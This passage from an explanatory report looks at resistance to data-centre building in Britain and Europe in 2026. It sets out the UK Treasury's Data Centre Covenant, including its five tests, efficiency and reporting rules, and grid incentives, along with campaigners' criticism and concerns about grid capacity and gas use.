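In *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*, an article for the American news site Inside Climate News, Carbonez (2026) connects the two countries through the building boom. According to its summary, Britain is following the United States in its bid to build for AI, and the resistance comes from people who find the industry moving in next door. The article appeared on 9 November, two days after the protests, but Carbonez did not write that the American revolt had spread to Britain.

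Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland told Jahangir that data centres had for years used a much higher share of electricity in Ireland than in many other European countries or American states. If heavy demand on the grid is what makes people angry, the Irish had reason to be angry before most Americans did. Aurora Gómez, the Spanish organiser, explained the timing differently, saying that villages in Spain were talking about data centres and mining while people in the cities were talking about AI, and that her group had finally brought the two conversations together.

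Jahangir also interviewed two journalists whose work gave Europeans reasons of their own to distrust the industry. Mei-Ling McNamara of Investigate Europe had exposed labour abuses on data-centre construction sites. Daniel Howden's organisation, Lighthouse Reports, had brought a legal challenge over EU secrecy about the environmental impact of data centres. The challenge relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

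Euronews had dropped the American angle from its summary by the end of the month. Euronews' *Europa* (2026), published on 30 November, is by Jonathan Benton, who also wrote the 5 November story about campaigners bringing the backlash to Europe. Its summary describes people from Ireland to Finland who are worried about energy use, waste, pollution and their surroundings. Benton may not have changed his mind about the causes, since the midterms were nearly four weeks old by then and no longer made a good opening.

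### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

The British government published its Data Centre Covenant on 28 October, before the American vote and nine days before the protests began, so it was not a response to either, although much of its press attention came in November. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, reported on 29 October that it was part of a package in Chancellor John Healey's autumn budget, meant to increase the number of data centres while keeping the support of local communities.

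The British government was clearly worried about opposition. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), it wrote that Britain would get the computing power it needs only if communities could see the benefits. Protests by British campaigners since at least February are enough to explain that worry. Ministers had surely heard about the American disputes, but the document's introduction mentions the United States only as one of the two countries with a larger AI market.

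The Treasury mainly argues that, as hospitals and the armed forces come to rely on AI, Britain should not depend almost entirely on computers in other countries. It estimates that the country needs 6GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. At full power, those sites would use electricity equivalent to about 13% of the country's 45GW winter peak. The target is also ambitious compared with the long-term scenarios of the grid operator, NESO. A source there told Alexander that, in those scenarios, data centres across Great Britain reach between 4GW and 6GW of connected capacity by 2030.

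The Covenant sets five tests. A data centre should:

- pay the energy costs it creates, so that households don't have to;
- invest in the local area;
- meet high environmental standards;
- create jobs and apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers;
- strengthen national security.

Developers of "strategic" data centres must agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, including an investment linked to the size of the site, on top of what planning law already makes them pay. New buildings should have a power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, of 1.3 or lower. A score of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads use 0.3 units of electricity for every unit the computers use. Strategic sites should also report their energy and water use every year, and supply waste heat to nearby buildings that can use it.

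The government only encourages most data centres to meet the tests, but strategic ones must meet them to get extra help. According to Alexander, that help includes reserved grid connections, faster planning and permission to generate power on site until the grid connection is ready. A "ministerial control centre" would oversee this.

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and that Britain was "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries cracked down. The text partly supports her, since a developer that fails the tests loses the extra help but can still apply to build, and the requirement to reuse heat applies only "wherever practical".

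The Treasury responds that binding rules on water, noise, air quality and pollution already apply to every site, and that the Covenant adds to them. The Covenant's incentives could also be stronger than Jones allows. Developers had asked for grid connections for about 140 projects, far more than the network could supply, so losing a place at the front of the queue might end a project. Whether the Covenant can be enforced in practice will depend on whether ministers ever refuse that place to a company that falls short.

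Jones also objects on climate grounds, and on-site generation matters most to this objection. Alexander cites a BBC report that developers of several large projects, including sites near Slough and Cardiff, are considering gas turbines. A government spokesperson replied that ministers "firmly expect" data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions only in "extremely limited circumstances". Murphy told Alexander that in Ireland, long queues and the pause in grid connections around Dublin had pushed operators towards separate sites that run on gas. Ireland's experience is awkward for the government, and also for campaigners who want a moratorium, because a pause that covers only grid connections can leave developers free to burn gas.

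Scotland would be affected early. Developers have planned or announced at least 6GW of data centres there, as much as the government's target for the whole UK. NESO argues that some of these could be useful because they could use power from nearby wind farms, which often produce more electricity than the network can carry south and are then paid to switch off. Irish politicians told Alexander that data centres had used up the new renewable power in their country, and Jones fears the same will happen in Britain. She contrasts the Covenant with Denmark's decision to put data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections.

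Langford (2026), a representative of the energy supplier SmartestEnergy, argues by contrast in the opinion article *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* that the Covenant will be worth something only if suppliers, developers and operators plan the growth together.
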